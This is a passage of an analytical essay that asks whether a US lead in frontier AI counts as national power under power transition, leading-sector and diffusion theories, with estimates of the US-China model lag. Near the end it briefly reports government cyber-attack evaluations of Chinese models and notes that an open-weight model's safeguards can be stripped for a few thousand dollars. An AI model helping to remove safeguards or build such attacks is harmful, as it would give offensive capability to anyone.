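Electricity is another limit. If each AI worker needed one kilowatt, roughly what one leading AI chip draws, all 485 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used in 2025 would run 55 million of them around the clock. The 1.5 billion in the table would need 27 times as much. The kilowatt is a guess, because nobody knows how many chips it would take to replace a typical worker. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes the American lead as clear but at risk, partly because AI requires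 so much new and reliable electricity. It notes that China and the Gulf states make decisions far more centrally, which plausibly makes it easier to build power stations and transmission lines quickly.

What a country gains from AI also depends on cost. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, assumes that one of the two countries builds AI of roughly human ability, and argues that this would not automatically bring dominance. The state would have to apply the AI to particular valuable tasks, more cheaply than the alternatives. An AI worker adds little where a person will do the job for less than the AI costs to run.

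Soldiers are harder to replace with computing power than office workers are, because drones and ground robots have to be built and repaired in factories. A government short of recruits could use these machines in place of young men, but this helps the country with more industry, and China manufactures more than the United States does.

### A second growth spurt

Power transition theory predicts that a challenger will overtake the dominant state because the dominant state has already had its burst of industrial growth. If AI gave mature economies a second burst, a possibility Organski allowed in his remark about automation, this reason would disappear, or at least not apply for some decades.

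Benzell and colleagues have tried to estimate how large such a burst might be by simulating the world economy to 2100 in 17 regions. They treat AI as a technology that lets capital do more of the work. In their "transformative" scenario, capital's share of American income rises from 34% in 2017 to 60% in 2050. Each year, every region uses whichever technology would produce more, its old one or the new one, and investors can move capital to any region.

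American firms adopt the new technology immediately because their workers are expensive. Chinese wages start at a fifth of the American level, so Chinese firms gain less from saving labour and don't adopt it until 2042. In the meantime, capital flows to the countries that have adopted it. American output in 2050 is 90% higher than it would be if automation had continued at its recent pace, while China's is 17% lower. World output is only 2% higher, so most of the American gain comes from investment that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

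The table gives China's GDP as a percentage of America's, calculated from the simulated outputs, so that readers can compare the results with the school's 80% to 120% band. The two economies start equal in 2017, as they roughly were at purchasing power parity.

| Scenario | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation continues at its recent pace | 135% | 117% | 104% |
| Automation about four times as fast | 112% | 102% | 96% |
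| Transformative AI | 59% | 65% | 67% |
| Transformative AI, older population forecast | 63% | 101% | 145% |

The transformative scenario closely resembles a second growth spurt. American output grows by about 4.7% a year until 2050, compared with 2.6% under ordinary automation. American growth then falls to 2% and China grows slightly faster, but China does not return to the parity band by 2100.

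If the theory is right, the faster but less than transformative scenario is less reassuring, because it keeps the two countries inside the parity band in all three of those years. A moderate American gain from AI would thus prolong parity, while a much larger one would end it.

The last row of the table uses the United Nations forecast of 2017, which put China's population at about a billion in 2100. With that many people, transformative AI only postpones China's rise. China draws level with the United States around 2075 and is far ahead by 2100. Population therefore still matters in this model even when machines do far more of the work, and the American advantage in the third row depends as much on Chinese birth rates as on AI.

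The simulated United States pulls ahead because its labour is expensive, its economy is more efficient overall, and its corporate taxes are low. It has hardly any head start in the frontier technology, and China would fall behind even if its AI systems were as good as American ones. The simulation supports the idea that AI can help a mature dominant state, but it does not show whether having systems six or twelve months ahead of a rival's adds anything.

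Its account of why China falls behind is also doubtful. Waiting to adopt a new technology makes sense when it requires expensive machinery, but much less so when it is software that costs little to copy and might undercut even Chinese wages. In the model, profit-seeking firms decide whether to adopt the technology, whereas the Chinese government actively promotes adoption. In August 2025 China's State Council published an "AI Plus" plan with targets for how widely the country should use AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030. Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which suggests that cheap labour has not made automation pointless there.

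The free movement of capital in the simulation is even harder to reconcile with power transition theory. Even with ordinary automation, about a third of Chinese wealth is invested abroad by 2100, and foreigners own more than half of America's capital stock. A dissatisfied challenger would surely hesitate to finance the dominant state's recovery on that scale, and the dominant state might refuse the money.

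So the challenger might gain as much as the dominant state, or more. It can copy methods that others paid to discover, it has more factories in which to use them, and its shrinking workforce gives it a strong reason to automate. The dominant state's more expensive labour also gives it a reason to automate, and for now it has better access to advanced chips. I would not put much trust in any single forecast of the net effect. *The Future of Global Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2022), which used an earlier, related model, found that China and India together would produce more than half of the world's output in 2100 if recent productivity growth continued, but only 16% under a different productivity projection.

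### Can governments use AI that companies own?

Political capacity turns a rich country into a powerful one, and frontier AI poses an unusual problem for it because private companies own the technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, public money drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, American private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The government can't assume it can use a technology just because an American company owns it.

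How much political capacity matters depends on the size of the lead. Suppose that China has three-quarters as much AI capability as the United States, by some agreed measure, but that the Chinese government can use 70% of its country's capability and the US government only 50%. The two governments then have almost equal amounts available (0.525 and 0.5, where total US capability is 1). A follower can therefore erase a narrow national lead without improving its technology.

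The US government usually gets AI by buying it. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum compared with what the companies themselves spend. The government also has leverage over companies that need its permits. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. This was closer to a negotiated fee than a tax, and it applied to hardware rather than AI models.

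A dispute in February 2026 tested how much power the US government had over AI companies beyond being a customer. The Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require firms to prioritise defence orders. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government showed that it could hurt the company, but in doing so it gave up a system that it had wanted to use more freely. In a war it might well act differently, and its legal power to compel firms would matter more than in peacetime.

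Beijing directs its companies more openly. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported, China's internet regulator told large technology firms to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. An American president would struggle to give domestic buyers such an order without a legal fight. But this control doesn't necessarily add to China's capacity. If the firms wanted the chips because nothing equally good was available at home, the government was giving up computing power in the short term in the hope of a stronger domestic industry later. Beijing can probably use a larger share of its companies' AI than Washington can, but exercising that control may leave it with less AI to use.

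Taxation is a less dramatic route, but it matters more for power transition theory because the school measures political capacity mostly by tax collection. AI could make taxes harder to collect by shifting income from wages to capital. In the transformative scenario of Benzell and colleagues, the American payroll tax rate needed to fund pensions in 2100 rises from 28% to 37.5%, because workers receive a smaller share of the country's output. Yet the overall tax burden on households falls from 47% of income to 26%, because the economy is much larger. The larger economy can supply the revenue, but the government has to be able to shift taxes from wages to consumption or capital, against the wishes of capital owners.

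China would have the more difficult adjustment. Even with ordinary automation, its payroll tax rate in the simulation rises from about 11% in 2017 to 38% in 2100 to support its retired population. With transformative AI, the years before Chinese firms adopt the technology are worse, because taxes on labour would approach or exceed 100% unless the government cut benefits. Pensions and military spending draw on the same revenue, so a challenger's economy can grow while the state has less to spend on competing with the dominant power.

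### AI as an instrument of government

AI might also improve government administration. Tax offices collect less than they are owed, partly because they can't check every return against every bank record and invoice. Software that can read all of these would find more unpaid tax with the same staff, and similar systems could handle benefit claims, permits or military call-ups. The gain would probably be largest where administration is weak. *Population, Power, and Security* describes China's social services as unevenly distributed and its institutional capacity to support its population as weak, which leaves it more room for improvement than a better-run state would have.

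CSET raises the possibility that AI's need for data favours authoritarian states, because they already watch and catalogue their populations. This may be right about surveillance, but surveillance is only part of what the theory means by political capacity. Identifying dissidents does not in itself help a government raise revenue or train engineers, and it might even reduce capacity if frightened officials stop reporting bad news. Evidence that AI raises capacity in the theory's sense on a national scale is still lacking.

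AI may also weaken states relative to other actors. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) expects it to give corporations, non-governmental organisations and wealthy individuals a larger role in world politics, much as the internet did. The paper accepts that powerful states will use AI to tighten their control, and that a decisive capability held by one great power could change this outcome, but it considers such a capability unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads so quickly. I think the comparison with the internet supports both sides. The internet gave activists and companies a worldwide audience, but the Chinese government learned to censor it and intelligence agencies learned to monitor it.

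Computing power also seems more likely to strengthen a handful of companies than non-state actors in general, since few charities, for example, can afford a data centre. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, told the European Center for Populism Studies that he worries about AI companies using very advanced systems to undermine democracy and about governments taking over such systems for authoritarian ends.

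These two dangers would affect how we measure national power in opposite ways. If governments took control of AI, a lead in it would add to state power more directly than almost any other private asset, since the state would not need to tax it first. If companies kept control and could refuse their governments, part of the American lead would belong to actors that power transition theory does not rank.

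## Do theories built on technology count a lead in one sector as power?

In the measures considered so far, technology counts only once it has changed something else, such as a country's output or the taxes its government collects. In several related theories, a country can rise directly through technology, either because its firms control a new industry or because it uses an invention more widely than its rivals do. An AI lead is more likely to count as power in these theories, although they differ on which kind of lead matters.

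### Leading sectors

A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. In George Modelski and William Thompson's theory, such industries drive a century-long cycle of world leadership. According to the publisher's summary of their 1996 book, *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (University of South Carolina Press), their central claim is that surges of economic creativity, which are tied to global war, determine which country leads.

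1. A cluster of innovations appears in one country and creates a new industry.
2. That country's firms have few competitors, so they earn monopoly profits until others learn to copy them.
3. The profits, and the growth that comes with them, pay for armed forces that can operate worldwide. Historically these were navies.
4. A global war settles which country leads. The winner writes many of the rules for trade.
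5. The innovations spread to other countries, the profits shrink, and rivals catch up.

Modelski and Thompson expect that in the second step one economy "literally dominates the leading sector during its phase of high growth". Ding (2021) quotes this line in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, a doctoral thesis that argues against this theory. On the third and fourth steps, *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena* adds that the leader has its own reasons to build a commanding lead in forces with global reach, because it depends on sea routes and distant resources that need policing.

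The indicators measure amounts of goods. For the centuries before industry, Modelski and Thompson counted long-distance trades such as Indian pepper. For the industrial period, Thompson borrowed ten indicators from the economic historian Walt Rostow, whose leading sectors were, in order, cotton textiles, railways and iron, then steel, chemicals and electricity, and then cars. Thompson added semiconductors and jet airframes from the 1950s onwards. He then compared the output of these sectors with the growth of the leading economies and found that the two moved together. Ding objects that such studies establish a correlation but do not investigate how one leads to the other.

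The timing is the weakest part of Modelski's scheme. In 1981 he divided each century of leadership into two long waves, each with a phase of faster growth and a phase of slower growth. The four phases corresponded to global war, the leader's dominance, its loss of legitimacy, and the scattering of power among rivals. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* points out that he never explained why a cycle of leadership should take two waves instead of one or three. His dates were also unusual. He called 1913 to 1946 an upswing, with the Great Depression as an interlude, while most scholars of long waves see a downswing. He separated the leadership cycle from the long waves in 1984, but the 1996 book pairs them again. In 1987 he expected the next challenge for world leadership to come from the Soviet Union, starting around 2030. These problems make the scheme an unreliable guide to where AI falls in the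 cycle.

The claim about profits can hold without the theory's timetable, and an AI lead fits it fairly clearly. AI would be the new leading sector, and a country would lead in it by having most of the industry's sales and profits. A better model would matter only if it brought in more money than a slightly worse one. A company that spent everything it earned on training the next model would have a lead but no monopoly profit, and if rivals could match each model within months, the company would have little time to earn one.

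Even a large profit might buy less military reach than the theory requires. Suppose AI companies one day sell $1 trillion of services a year, American firms have 70% of this market and keep 30% of their sales as profit, and the government taxes that profit at 20%. The government would receive $42 billion, about 4% of what the United States already spends on its armed forces. The Portuguese crown ran the pepper trade itself, so its profits could go straight into ships. In a modern economy, a new industry would have to be enormous to finance world leadership on its own. It could contribute more by speeding up growth in other industries, but that would depend on how those industries use the technology.

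Thompson has since moved some way in this direction. He still treats leading sectors as central, but argues against separating technological innovation from the setting in which it happens, including population.

### Gilpin's costs and Copeland's three kinds of power

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin examined how technology makes the international order easier or harder to change. With better ships, weapons or communications, a state may need fewer resources to conquer a territory, control it or trade with it. A state that had accepted the order may then find that changing it is worth the effort.

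An invented example shows how an AI lead would affect this calculation. Suppose a challenger would gain 100 from a new order, has a 60% chance of achieving it, and would lose 50 by trying, whether or not it succeeded. The expected gain is 60, which is more than 50, so the challenger has a reason to try. If the dominant state's AI lead cuts the chance of success to 40%, the expected gain falls to 40 and the challenger is better off waiting. The lead then counts as power in the third sense because it changes the challenger's behaviour, even though neither country's output has changed.

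But Gilpin also thought that techniques spread from the leading state to its rivals. Once the challenger has equally good systems, its chance of success goes back to 60%. On his account, a lead in AI would postpone the challenge for about as long as rivals took to catch up. The same calculation applies to the dominant state. If AI made it easy for the United States to impose new rules on others, Gilpin would expect it to consider doing so, even though it already benefits from the existing ones.

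Gilpin gave a second reason why technology might favour challengers. As Ding recounts, he thought that a national economy well suited to one era's technology was likely to be badly suited to the next, partly because established interests resist change. This is plausible for particular industries, but as a general rule it would predict more overtaking than we see. Some leading countries adapt and pull further ahead, and many poor ones never catch up.

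Copeland's theory of declining states is more useful for classifying an AI lead, because it distinguishes three kinds of power. Military power is the forces a state could fight with now. Economic power is its present output. Potential power is what it could turn into either of these later, such as people, raw materials, land and technical knowledge. A state that is declining only in military power can rearm, but one that is falling behind in the other two cannot expect to recover. In his best-known example, Germany before 1914 had a stronger army than Russia but feared what Russia would become once it had industrialised its much larger population.

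An AI lead could fall under any of the three kinds of power. Systems already in use by the armed forces would belong to military power, extra output from AI to economic power, and researchers, chips and unreleased models to potential power. Two leads of the same length in months could have opposite effects, depending on the category. If the United States expected decades of faster growth from AI, its leaders would have less reason to fear decline, and Copeland would expect them to be more patient. If the lead gave them only better weapons for a few years while China's economy kept growing, they would be at a temporary peak, which makes preventive war tempting.

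Copeland's theory depends on what leaders expect. A government's belief that AI will reverse its decline would shape its policy even if the belief were wrong.

### Ding's alternative

Ding argues against the idea that a country rises by dominating new industries. George Washington University's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a summary of the book that grew out of his thesis, says he shifts attention from the state that first introduced an innovation to those that adapted to it at scale. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) gives a similar account of Ding's main claim, that adoption across many sectors drives long-run growth and determines which nations rise.

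The claim is about general-purpose technologies, of which electricity is the standard example. Ding uses the economists' definition, under which such a technology can keep improving for a long time, has many uses in many industries, and depends for most of its benefit on changes in other technologies and in the way people work.

Electricity illustrates the last part. Factories used to have one steam engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could lay out the whole factory differently. Owners also needed electricians, power stations and steam turbines. The first dynamo practical for industry appeared in the 1870s, but electricity's main boost to American manufacturing productivity did not come until the 1920s.

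Ding infers that the country that makes these adjustments fastest stands to gain the most. By diffusion he means the spread of a technology's successful use within one country's economy, not just the purchase of equipment. The main constraint in his account is the number of ordinary engineers who can fit a technology to a particular workshop or office. He calls the schools and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". He identifies four differences between his theory and the leading-sector theory.

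| | Leading sectors | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When most of the growth comes | Early, while the industry is new | Late, often after decades |
| What gives a country its advantage | A near-monopoly on innovation | Wider use at home |
| Where the growth happens | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
| Whose skills matter most | Top scientists and inventors | A large number of engineers |

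Ding's argument assumes that the most advanced economies can quickly copy or license each other's inventions, so being first brings them little. He cites econometric research that supports this, and the history of electricity supports it too. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. Ding does accept that inventing a technology can help a country adopt it widely. Knowledge tends to stay near where it arose, and countries with leading electrical firms found it easier to electrify.

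Ding's assumption that rivals can get the technology may or may not hold for AI. A rival can copy a published method or download a model whose developer has released it, but it can't do much with either without enough chips. If the leader could deny its rivals the technology for a decade, Ding's separation between inventing and using would no longer hold, because only the leader would have the technology to spread. If rivals lag by only months, his assumption is about as safe as it was for electricity.

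He thinks the United States is better placed in the present rivalry because of its computer science departments and the engineers they train. He also thinks American policymakers worry too much about cutting-edge techniques leaking to China, and that turning away the Chinese students who add to the supply of AI engineers would harm the United States more than the leaks would. Someone can therefore believe that the United States is ahead in the contest over AI while giving its lead in frontier models almost no weight.

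### The industrial revolutions as a test

Both explanations fit Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution. Leading-sector theorists point to cotton textiles and steam power, new industries in which Britain was far ahead. Ding points to iron machinery, which spread gradually through many industries because Britain had many mechanics, some of them helped by night lectures at mechanics' institutes. France could obtain British machines but had too few people to maintain and adapt them.

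Britain's rise is consistent with both explanations, because Britain had the cotton mills as well as the mechanics. Distinguishing between them requires evidence of when productivity rose and in how many industries. Ding argues that it rose late and across many industries, but he acknowledges that estimates of what each sector contributed between 1780 and 1860 differ. Britain's rise also counts as a power transition only if power is measured by efficiency as well as total output, because China still had the largest total output in this period.

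The second industrial revolution is a better test of the two views, because two countries overtook Britain. By 1914 German firms made 90% of the world's synthetic dyes, and German companies also had the largest share of electrical exports. Yet the United States became the leading economy, whereas one would expect Germany to have done so if dominating new industries decided the matter. Ding's explanation for chemicals is that Germany had more and better chemists, but the Americans were first to make chemical engineering a separate discipline, which allowed many other industries to use chemical processes.

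The inventions in electricity came close together, but the United States used them much more widely than other countries did. In 1887 it had nearly three times as much incandescent lighting as Germany, which ranked second. In 1900 it had ten times the length of electric tramlines, and in 1913 more than twice the capacity to generate alternating current.

These figures are good evidence that countries with similar technology can use it to very different degrees, but they help less to explain how the United States overtook Britain. In Kugler and Organski's figures, Britain's share of the combined output of six major powers fell from 19.3% in 1870 to 14.3% in 1913, while the United States' share rose from 19.6% to 36.0%. The two were therefore level in 1870, when hardly anyone used electricity. If the ratio between them changed at a steady rate, the United States left the parity band in about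 1878, four years before anyone opened a central power station. On Ding's own timing, the main gains from electricity came after 1913.

Ding gives machine tools the larger role. American factories used them to make interchangeable parts, a practice that had been spreading since the middle of the century. This fits the dates much better, and it counts against leading-sector theory, since the machine-tool industry was neither new nor ever very large. But population growth also contributed a good deal. Between 1870 and 1913 the American population rose from about 40 million to 98 million, while the United Kingdom's rose from 31 million to 46 million. American output per person, calculated from Kugler and Organski's shares, went from 79% of the British level to 118%. The ratio of American to British output grew to about two and a half times its 1870 level. Faster population growth accounts for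 slightly more than half of that increase, which leaves the rest for any theory about technology to explain.

Modelski and Thompson have a reasonable reply about Germany. In their scheme, a country needs forces with global reach as well as leading industries, and it must be on the winning side of a global war. Germany was the challenger and lost. They date American leadership from 1945, when the United States had the largest navy, so Germany's failure to become the leading power by 1914 does not contradict their theory. But this defence makes their explanation of leadership depend less on dominating an industry and more on winning the war.

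Ding's argument depends most on the case of Japan. From 1960 to 1990, Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's, and its firms came to dominate consumer electronics and several kinds of semiconductor. Its share of the six powers' output rose from 5.0% in 1950 to 16.8% in 1980, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But in the 1990s Japan's productivity stopped catching up with America's, while computers spread much further through American offices and shops than through Japanese ones.

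Ding published a book on this argument, which *Asia Policy* discussed in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). One reviewer, David Kang, offers a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to catch up with the United States. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, so he thinks it would have needed three times America's output per person to match the American economy in size. Ding replies that Japan had about half as many people as America, and that it was a serious rival anyway. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%.

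The two figures in this reply are inconsistent, because a country with half as many people and 85% of the output per person has about 43% of the total output, not 71%. The 71% probably uses market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was expensive, and the 85% purchasing power parity. Kugler and Organski's shares put Japan at 46% of the United States in 1980, which is close to 43%. On that measure Japan never came near the 80% that marks the start of parity, and to reach it Japan would have needed 1.6 times as much output per person as the United States. Kang is therefore right by the standard of power transition theory, which ranks countries by total output.

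Ding can still ask why Japanese productivity stalled, because a small population does not explain it. The slow spread of computers is plausibly part of the answer. Kang suggests that Japan's politicians and voters were comfortable and put off economic reform, and the collapse of Japanese share and property prices at the start of the 1990s surely mattered as well. So Japan is strong evidence that a country can dominate a leading sector without becoming the leading economy, but weaker evidence that diffusion was what it lacked.

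### How far the argument carries over to AI

Three industrial revolutions are too few cases to establish a general law. In the first, the winner had the advantages that both theories call for, so most of the evidence for choosing between them comes from Germany and Japan. Ding's book adds a statistical chapter covering many more countries, but it tests whether engineering skills help computers to spread, which is the early part of his causal chain. It can't show that wider use of computers changes the order of the great powers.

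Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. If nobody can identify a general-purpose technology before it has transformed the economy, advice to spread such technologies is not much use. Ding answers that there are ways to recognise one early, for example by counting how many different classes of patent use its vocabulary. The objection has little force for AI, since hardly anyone doubts that AI has many uses. The long delay is a more serious problem. If a technology takes a generation to reach most of the economy, then governments settle the outcome through school and university places decades before any overtaking, and a lead at the frontier this year is very weak evidence of that outcome.

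AI might take less than a generation to spread. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether it could differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and its ability to replicate itself might drive its diffusion. They leave the question open, but AI could plausibly avoid some of the delays that slowed electricity, which spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and train engineers. If AI systems could do much of the redesigning, a country would not need to wait for the engineers, and the constraint on which Ding builds his theory would loosen. The country with the best systems might then also adopt AI fastest.

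The value of a short lead depends heavily on this. The figures below are for two imaginary countries where the share of firms using AI well follows the usual S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Adoption time here means the time that share takes to go from 10% to 90%.

| | Largest gap between the countries | Time with a gap above 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both take 30 years, one starts seven months late | 2 points | None |
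| Both start together, one takes 30 years and the other 40 | 18 points | About 24 years |
| Both take 3 years, one starts seven months late | 21 points | About 2½ years |

A head start of seven months makes almost no difference when AI spreads slowly through the economy, and Ding is right to look at the speed of adoption instead. If AI spreads quickly, the same head start opens a gap as large as the one produced by a decade's difference in adoption speed, but the gap closes within a few years. It would matter to power transition theory only if the leading country used those years to gain a lasting advantage, for instance by using AI to build better AI and starting the next race further ahead.

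The whole economy may not be able to adjust in three years. Companies would still have to replace machines and buildings, courts and regulators would have to decide who is liable for mistakes, and employees who expected to lose their jobs would resist. Wei and Solingen also mention political firewalls, which are deliberate obstacles to a technology, such as American efforts to block renewable energy. A government could obstruct AI at home in the same way while its companies still had the best models in the world.

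### What each theory would need to see

Modelski and Thompson would count a lead in AI as power if one country's firms had most of the world's AI sales and profits for years, and if that money visibly supported growth and armed forces with global reach. The relevant data would be market shares and company accounts. The gap between the best American and Chinese models would matter only as an early sign of who would earn the profits.

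Testing Gilpin's theory requires evidence about governments' calculations, such as signs that Beijing had put off an attempt to revise the international order because of American AI, or that Washington had become more demanding because of it. If either effect disappeared as soon as China had comparable systems, that would support his view that such advantages spread to rivals. To apply Copeland's theory, one would need to know what leaders in both capitals believe about the next twenty years, and in particular whether American officials expect AI to halt a long-term decline or only delay it.

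Ding would need to find that firms in many unrelated industries were using AI more productively in one country than in the other, and that national productivity was beginning to diverge. This is hard to observe. The historian Victor Seow notes in the roundtable that someone has to decide what counts as successful uptake, and that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy in practice. A survey in which 80% of firms say they use AI could reflect either a transformed economy or widespread use for minor tasks such as drafting emails.

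These theorists could draw contradictory conclusions from the same facts. Suppose that for ten years American companies have the best models and collect most of the profits, while Chinese factories, hospitals and offices make better use of models half a year older. Modelski and Thompson would conclude that American power had held up, while Ding would conclude that China was overtaking the United States.

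## How large is the AI lead today, and how long does it last?

In that example, Chinese factories and offices used models half a year older than the American ones. The actual lag at the end of 2026 seems to be about that long, but estimates made during the year range from two to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

### Months behind the frontier

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

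CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure by a different method. It used all the models' answers to test questions to estimate together how able each model is and how hard each question is. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with American systems only two months old. The choice of tests is enough to explain the difference from CAISI's figure. In one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and the best American model 100%. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so its figure is more trustworthy, although a US agency is hardly a neutral judge of the American lead. The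 Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI shows the gap widening, while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It beat the best American models at building the visible part of websites, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported, and some people thought the American lead had gone. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that K3 outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot itself published. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis in July and ninth by mid-September. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists four companies whose newer models had passed it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI),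 all of them American. The top companies change places every few weeks, but if they are all in one country, these changes don't affect the balance of power between states.

Two well-known reports find almost no gap. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 3% in October, down from 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes its conclusion that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". That contradicts Epoch's record of an unbroken American lead at the frontier, so even which country is first depends on the test.

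Bloomberg's 3% gap is between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 out of 100 on a test called LiveBench. It doesn't measure the lead in time, and it is hard to say whether it is small, since the same gap could equally be described as the Chinese model making 14% more errors. When both models answer most questions correctly, their scores can't differ much, even if their abilities on harder problems do.

By late November the estimates had moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the best American model 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47, though Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models. The article also cites an Epoch comparison of two slightly older models that found a lag of six to seven months. Its figure of nine months is a guess about how long the lag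 could become if new restrictions are effective. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months. The best estimate for late 2026 is probably six to eight months.

### Open weights and cyber skills

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a company that sells a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. The best American models are closed and most of the best Chinese ones are open, so writers often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between the two countries.

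Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026. If the best open model is Chinese, as it was in November, then by this measure China is no further behind than the open models, because its best model of any kind is at least as good. The seven-month average gap between the countries goes back to 2023. The difference between the two averages therefore mostly reflects different dates and methods, not an extra three months of American advantage.

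Epoch also puts the gap between open and closed models at 8 points on its index. The frontier has risen 14 points a year on that index, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, not four. The timing of releases may explain the discrepancy. For example, a follower might release a model every six months that matches the frontier of four months earlier. Measurements taken on release days would put it four months behind, but its average lag over the year would be seven months, because the lag grows to ten months just before each new release.

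Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a July analysis of cyber skills by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. On 70 tests of particular hacking skills, two Chinese open-weight models did about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

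Kimi K3 did not close the American lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

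Four months later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warned that one could no longer assume a safe six-month lag in cybersecurity. The report cited a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September, an American developer had reported that this model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The committees' better point is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, which gives everybody a capability that one company had closely held. How useful such skills are to an army is a separate question.

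### How much can change in seven months?

A lead in time is not a lead in level. Suppose one measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of skilled human work, and that this length doubles at regular intervals. Then

leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If the follower lags by seven months and the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, the leader's systems can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the follower's can (2^(7/4) = 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4).

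| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

If a follower cut its lag from seven months to four while the doubling time fell from four months to two, it would be further behind in what its systems could do. On Epoch's index, a seven-month lag is worth about 8 points at the recent rate of 14 points a year. It would be worth only 3.5 points at 6 points a year, the rate for models that do not reason step by step before answering.

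CAISI's results also give the gap in level directly. It scored GPT-5.5, the best American model in its comparison, at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so a gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5. What that looks like depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance |
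|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

The American model is much better on hard tasks, but hardly any customer would notice a difference on easy ones. This is why one person can call the gap closed and another can call it enormous in the same month. It also suggests that the lead's importance depends on whether a country's economy or army needs the hard tasks done.

### Chips, money and people

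Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by then, roughly a third of China's total. That implies China had about 2 million, or a tenth of the world's total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share at about 15% and that of all other countries besides the United States at 10%. This leaves 75% for the United States, which is five times China's share, while 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at sixteen to one.

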